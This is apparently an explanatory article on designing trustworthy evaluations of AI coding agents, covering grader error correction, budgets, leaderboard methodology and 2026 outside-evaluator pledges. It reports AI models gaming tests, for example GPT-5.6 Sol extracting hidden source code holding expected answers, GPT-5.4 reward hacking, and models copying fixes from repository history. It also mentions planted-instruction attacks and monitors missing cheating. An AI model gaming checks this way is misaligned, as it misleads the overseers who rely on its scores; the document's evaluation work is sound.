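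An impossible result can be a warning. With the old error rates, a reported score of 97% would correct to 104%. A small overshoot may be chance, but a large one suggests the rates no longer apply. Most failures give no such sign. A result of 87.6%, for example, is plausible. The best protection is to draw new calibration cases from the tested agent's attempts after the run, particularly its passes, and have people check them.

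### How to count runs in which the agent cheated

Even with perfect detection, an evaluator has to decide how to score a cheating run. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Its score is 50% if the cheating runs count as failures, 62.5% if the evaluator discards them and 70% if they count as successes.

The choice had a far larger effect when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. It defined cheating as using bugs in the test environment or strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

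| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the ends of the interval for METR's usual rule differ by a factor of eight. Reporting only "11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40" would therefore omit the larger uncertainty, which comes from the choice of rule rather than from chance.

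Counting the runs with cheating as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all, and discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it did not cheat. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours.

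The experiments on copied fixes, described earlier, offer a rough test of these assumptions because the researchers repeated the runs with access to the solutions restricted. For Claude Opus 4.8, counting the passes with retrieved fixes as failures gave a score that was much too low, and counting them as successes gave one that was too high. Discarding them would have given 71.4%, close to the 73.0% it scored with access restricted. Discarding them also came within two points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the result was 9 points too low for GLM-5.3-Flash and 14 too low for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. No rule was reliably accurate, so it is better to restrict access to the solutions and run the affected tasks again.

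METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

METR published its next capability update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). More long tasks should make an estimate less dependent on a handful of runs, but evaluators still have to decide how to count a run in which the model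 cheated. They should choose that rule before seeing the results and also publish the score under the other two rules.

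## Assembling the programme and the gaps in current practice

The methods in the earlier sections depend on one another, so an evaluator has to apply them in the right order. Repairing a broken test before the main runs takes perhaps an hour. If the evaluator finds the fault after the runs, the repair tends to favour the models whose failures revealed it, and the evaluator may have to pay for some of the runs again.

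### Stages, owners and stopping conditions

| Stage | Owner | Output | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision and the claim | The person who will act on the result | One page naming the decision, the claim and the result that would change it | No likely result would change the decision |
| 2. Define the attacker | Security lead | What the attacker knows, can alter and can spend | The sandbox cannot contain the planned attacks |
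| 3. Record where tasks came from | Task curator | Source, author and date of each task, and who has seen its solution | Too few tasks have a history that supports the claim |
| 4. Attack the benchmark | Someone who did not build it | Working exploits and repairs | An empty submission or a known exploit still passes |
| 5. Calibrate the graders | Reviewers who see neither the agent's name nor the verdict | Sensitivity and specificity | The errors are large enough to reverse the decision |
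| 6. Run the agent | Run operator | Patches, transcripts and exact settings | An agent gets outside its limits, or the settings change |
| 7. Review the transcripts | Reviewers outside the run team | A list of invalid runs, with evidence | The same new shortcut appears in many runs |
| 8. Correct the score | Statistician | Corrected score, margin of error and the score under other counting rules | The agent's errors no longer resemble the calibration cases |
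| 9. Report and retire tasks | An editor who does not work for the agent's developer | Public report and a retirement date for each task | The developer tries to remove a finding because it is unfavourable |

After stopping, the evaluator usually goes back a stage or two. For example, if reviewers find a new shortcut, the evaluator closes it and repeats the affected runs. If the corrected score is too imprecise to settle the decision, the evaluator should say so in the report.

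Each owner needs the authority to stop the work without asking the people waiting for the score. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face breach and let the evaluation continue. A small team can combine most roles, but nobody who benefits from a high score should decide which runs are invalid.

The claim that an evaluation is meant to support determines much of its set-up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim. To show what an agent can do at its best, the evaluator should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user would have. To compare agents, the evaluator should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and choose the harness or harnesses in advance. To show that a safeguard works, the evaluator needs the strongest attack that the expected attacker could mount.

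The playbook suggests Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source harness, for comparing coding agents. OpenAI's models may be better adapted to it than competing models are, so a fair comparison should include at least one other harness.

A low limit on tokens (the units of text a model processes) can make an agent look less capable than it is. In a cyber test by AISI that OpenAI cites, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. When performance is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

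The playbook's suggestion to report the expected cost of a success is especially useful for attacks. An attack that works once in 200 tries, at $4 a try, costs about $800 per success on average. That is cheap if a success gives the attacker a company's passwords, even though the success rate seems negligible.

### A plan for 200 tasks

Suppose a company uses Agent A to fix bugs without supervision and is considering Agent B. It prepares 200 tasks from recent fixes in its private code, five from each of 40 repositories, and seals the environment so that neither agent can reach the real fixes. It also plants malicious instructions in 40 of the tasks and gives an adaptive attacker 25 attempts at each task against each agent.

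The company decides in advance to switch only if Agent B's lead is larger than its margin of error and the attacker succeeds in no more scenarios against Agent B than against Agent A.

Every quantity in this budget is an assumption. An engineer's hour costs $100, and a run costs $4, including a model's review of the transcript.

| Work | Assumption | Hours | Model costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare tasks | 3 hours each | 600 | – |
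| Audit tasks | A second engineer, 1 hour each | 200 | – |
| Separate the graders from the agent's code | Half an hour and $10 per task | 100 | $2,000 |
| Attack the benchmark | 40 hours and 400 runs | 40 | $1,600 |
| Calibrate the graders | 100 pilot attempts, with two people spending half an hour on each | 100 | $400 |
| Main runs | 3 per task for each agent, or 1,200 | – | $4,800 |
| Planted instructions | 2 hours per scenario and 2,000 runs | 80 | $8,000 |
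| Transcript review | 120 flagged and 120 unflagged runs, 15 minutes each | 60 | – |
| Human verdicts for the correction | 200 random attempts per agent, 1 hour each | 400 | – |
| Analysis and report | – | 80 | – |
| Total | – | 1,660 | $16,800 |

The whole plan costs $182,800, about nine-tenths of it for labour. Dan and colleagues' audit of SWE-Bench Pro took about 33 minutes of engineers' time per task, so an hour to audit each task is probably enough. The estimate of three hours to prepare each task is closer to a guess.

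The company goes back to task preparation if the audit finds faults in more than 20 tasks, and it repairs the grader if reviewers disagree with more than 10 of the 100 pilot verdicts. It pauses every run if the sandbox makes any connection to the outside world.

The plan can detect only a large lead. If the agents' chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as in Miller's example, three runs per task give each score a margin of 5.2 points. A correlation of 0.1 between tasks from the same repository widens this to 6.1 points. If the agents' results are also correlated at 0.5 across tasks, the margin on the difference between their scores is 6.1 points too.

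Grader errors add to this uncertainty. If the grader wrongly passes 6% of all attempts and wrongly fails 2%, the company can use 200 human verdicts per agent to correct the difference between the agents to within about 5.5 points. Together, the two sources of error give a margin of about 8.2 points. A company that would switch agents for a three-point lead should not start this evaluation, because it is very unlikely to get a clear answer.

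There are several ways to change the cost:

- Doubling the main runs adds $4,800 and reduces the margin to 7.7 points.
- Halving the number of coding tasks saves about $49,000 and raises the margin to 10.2 points.
- Dropping the final human verdicts saves $40,000 and appears to reduce the margin to 6.1 points, but only because the calculation then ignores the grader's errors.

The last saving is the most tempting, because it makes the evaluation both cheaper and apparently more precise.

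Good results from the other checks would not rule out problems either. If the attacker failed in all 40 scenarios, up to about 7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable, even if 25 attempts were always enough to find a weakness. If the reviewers found no cheating in the 120 unflagged transcripts they read, about 27 of all 1,080 unflagged runs could still involve cheating.

### What published evaluations report

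Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* sets out some of the most detailed rules of any public leaderboard. The November 2026 version averages scores from FrontierCode (changes to real projects), Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas (questions about code). The table compares the methodology with examples from AI developers and evaluation bodies. The examples show that each item can be reported, but each organisation may not always report it.

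| Item | Coding Agent Index | Example from another evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination checks | Looks for copied solutions on two benchmarks; tests for training contamination not reported | Anthropic estimates whether a patch came from memory |
| Network rules | FrontierCode allows internet access but gives zero for looking up the original fix | CAISI runs coding evaluations offline |
| Attacker budget | Not applicable, since nobody attacks the agents | Anthropic allowed 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios |
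| Grader error rates | Not reported | OpenAI compared two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro's tests, though this gives only their agreement |
| Transcript review | Rules and model judges on two benchmarks | AISI used a monitor model and warned that it missed some cheating |
| Invalid runs | Timeouts and refusals that end an attempt score zero | METR published GPT-5.6 Sol's results under three counting rules |
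| Uncertainty | Not reported | METR published 95% intervals for two of those rules |

Publishers may have run checks that they do not report. Artificial Analysis has evidently studied how its judge behaves, since it reworded 127 of SWE-Atlas's 1,306 grading criteria to make the verdicts more consistent. But it does not report how often the judge is wrong. That error rate matters because the index uses GPT and Claude models as judges and also ranks agents built on both families.

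The missing margin of error is easier to estimate. Under the same assumption of evenly spread chances, it is roughly 4.3 points for the index. About half of the index's variance comes from Terminal-Bench, which has only 66 tasks but counts for a third of the score. Adding terminal tasks would therefore narrow the margin more than adding the same number of tasks to either of the other benchmarks.

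The Artificial Analysis index is unusually clear about refusals. Security tasks can trigger a developer's safeguards, so Artificial Analysis reports the share of attempts that ended in a refusal. If this was 2%, refusals lowered the agent's score by at most two points. But some agents switch to another model after a refusal, and the index scores the completed attempt normally, so part of an agent's score may come from a model other than the one named.

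METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows how much transcript review can change a result. The model's time horizon was about 13 hours at first, according to OpenAI, but fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successful runs and METR excluded those that came from reward hacking (cheating the grader).

### Checklists and audit trails

Official guidance on evaluating coding agents has a large gap. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring and to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover agent evaluations, adversarial testing or the interpretation of results, which make up most of the programme described here.

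For agents, it refers readers to other guides, including the paper by Zhu and colleagues that introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist covers whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test, whether a pass means that the agent completed the task, and whether the benchmark's developers report its weaknesses. These are the right questions for choosing a benchmark, but they cannot guarantee a good evaluation, because the score also depends on how the evaluator runs the benchmark.

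OpenAI's playbook is more useful for describing a run. It recommends reporting the claim, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the methods used to elicit the agent's abilities, the checks for problems such as contamination, and how any confirmed problems affected the score. But it omits the grader's error rates and a margin of error, so an evaluation could follow it completely and still leave readers unable to judge whether a three-point lead is meaningful.

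*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which hidden requirements the tests contain, how the publisher limited leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report a separate score for that part.

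This would have helped after OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, other evaluators could have recalculated old scores without the broken tasks, and researchers could have checked whether later audits found the same faults.

A separate score for the cleaner tasks can be misleading, because those tasks may be easier and the way auditors choose which tasks to examine can favour some models. The publisher should therefore explain how the auditors chose the tasks and report the separate score for every agent.

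Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, where the gap is largest. In its launch announcement for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported 73.1% for the model on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the benchmark's composition or how it had checked the benchmark, so outsiders cannot test whether the 4.6-point rise is real progress. In the same announcement, OpenAI did attach a warning about memorisation to its score on the public SWE-Bench Pro.

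Publishing an audit trail that includes a test's hidden requirements gives agents part of the answer while the benchmark is still in use. The publisher can avoid this by first giving the details only to an outside auditor, then publishing them when it retires the task.

### Replacing a compromised benchmark

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in June 2026 because of the copied fixes. The switch raised the score of Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76, according to The Decoder. This put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73, and one point behind Claude Code with Fable 5.

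Neither Codex nor GPT-5.5 had to improve for this to happen. If the index weighted its three benchmarks equally, as it does now, an 11-point rise means that GPT-5.5 scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than the 31 it scored on SWE-Bench Pro. If the June index had a margin of error similar to today's, it could not reliably separate the top three agents either.

Replacing SWE-Bench Pro was still the right decision. VentureBeat reported Datacurve's claim that Claude models had been reading the answers in the repository history. Datacurve had an interest in finding fault with the benchmark it hoped to replace, but Cursor found the same problem independently, and OpenAI's audit later found many broken tasks. Sealing the history would have stopped models from reading the answers there, but it would not have repaired those tasks.

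Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in October, and a new version of FrontierCode followed in November. Frequent changes make it harder for developers to tune their agents to the tests, but they also mean that old and new scores can't be compared directly. An evaluator can link the two sets of scores by running several agents on both benchmarks before retiring the old one. METR did something similar in its Time Horizon 1.1 update, when it expanded its task set, changed its evaluation software and re-evaluated models with the new set-up.

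Updating a grader takes fewer resources when the evaluator has saved the agents' work, because the agents do not have to run again. Artificial Analysis applied the new graders for Terminal-Bench 4.1 to saved attempts. Regrading saved attempts works only if the instructions and environment stay the same, because an agent might have acted differently under new conditions.

The company in the 200-task plan could set its retirement rules at the start. It would retire a task once the solution became public or someone found a fault that the company couldn't fix. If both agents always passed a task, the task would no longer help distinguish between them, so the company would move it to a separate set for detecting declines in performance.

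### Private tasks and outside scrutiny

Keeping FrontierCode's tasks private helps to keep them out of training data but makes it harder for outsiders to find broken tests. Cognition, which built FrontierCode, also makes the coding agent Devin, so it has an interest in how agents rank. Nothing suggests that it favours its own product, but an independent audit would be more reassuring than the company's word.

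CAISI notes that SWE-bench's published logs let outsiders measure the effect of the commit-history loophole after its discovery. CAISI suggests publishing data on a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private.

That subset has to be random, because a publisher choosing by hand would naturally pick its best tasks. With a 200-task benchmark, for example, the publisher could release 50. If outsiders found no broken tasks among them, up to about 6% of the remaining 150 might still be broken. One or two outside engineers could examine the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. The publisher could also release each batch in full when retiring it, so that outsiders could eventually check every published score.

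This arrangement is less practical for the company in the worked plan because its tasks contain its own code. It could still publish its procedure, error rates and task-by-task results without revealing the tasks.

### What the pledges of 2026 require

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the models and how the company trains them (pledge quoted in full in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

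These promises concern who can look inside a company and, as described, set no standard for the accuracy of its tests. A company could keep them while relying on a grader whose error rates nobody had measured. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a quality standard. NAAIMES notes that the code requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate internal validity (the results are sound in the test) and external validity (they carry over to real use).

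Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI on access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public, but it can't veto METR's findings.

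Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report but needs the company's approval to publish. Even an excellent evaluation is poor evidence if the developer can suppress it, because readers see only the results the developer accepted.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces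 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Transluce's six-week pilot is the most relevant to the quality of evaluations, because its staff will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The staff were due to start in early December. They can read the model's raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many old transcripts. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only internally. It can publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how each refusal affected its conclusions.

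Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This right is valuable because it lets readers distinguish a question with a reassuring answer from one the assessors could not settle.

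An evaluator's independence also depends on money, personal ties and who can end the evaluation arrangement. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The second objection is stronger, because a voluntary arrangement has no obvious way to prevent this. Personal ties are hard to avoid because few people have the expertise, but evaluators can disclose them and assign staff accordingly.

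Commercial ties are easier to rule out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, Anthropic's first named evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff.

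Even a fully independent team needs enough time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR and Redwood's three investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had considerably worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators described this limitation themselves.

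Longer embedded projects could provide better evidence if the assessors reserve time for human review. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027. In that assessment, Transluce could label a random sample of old transcripts without seeing the verdicts of OpenAI's monitors, then publish how much misbehaviour the monitors missed.
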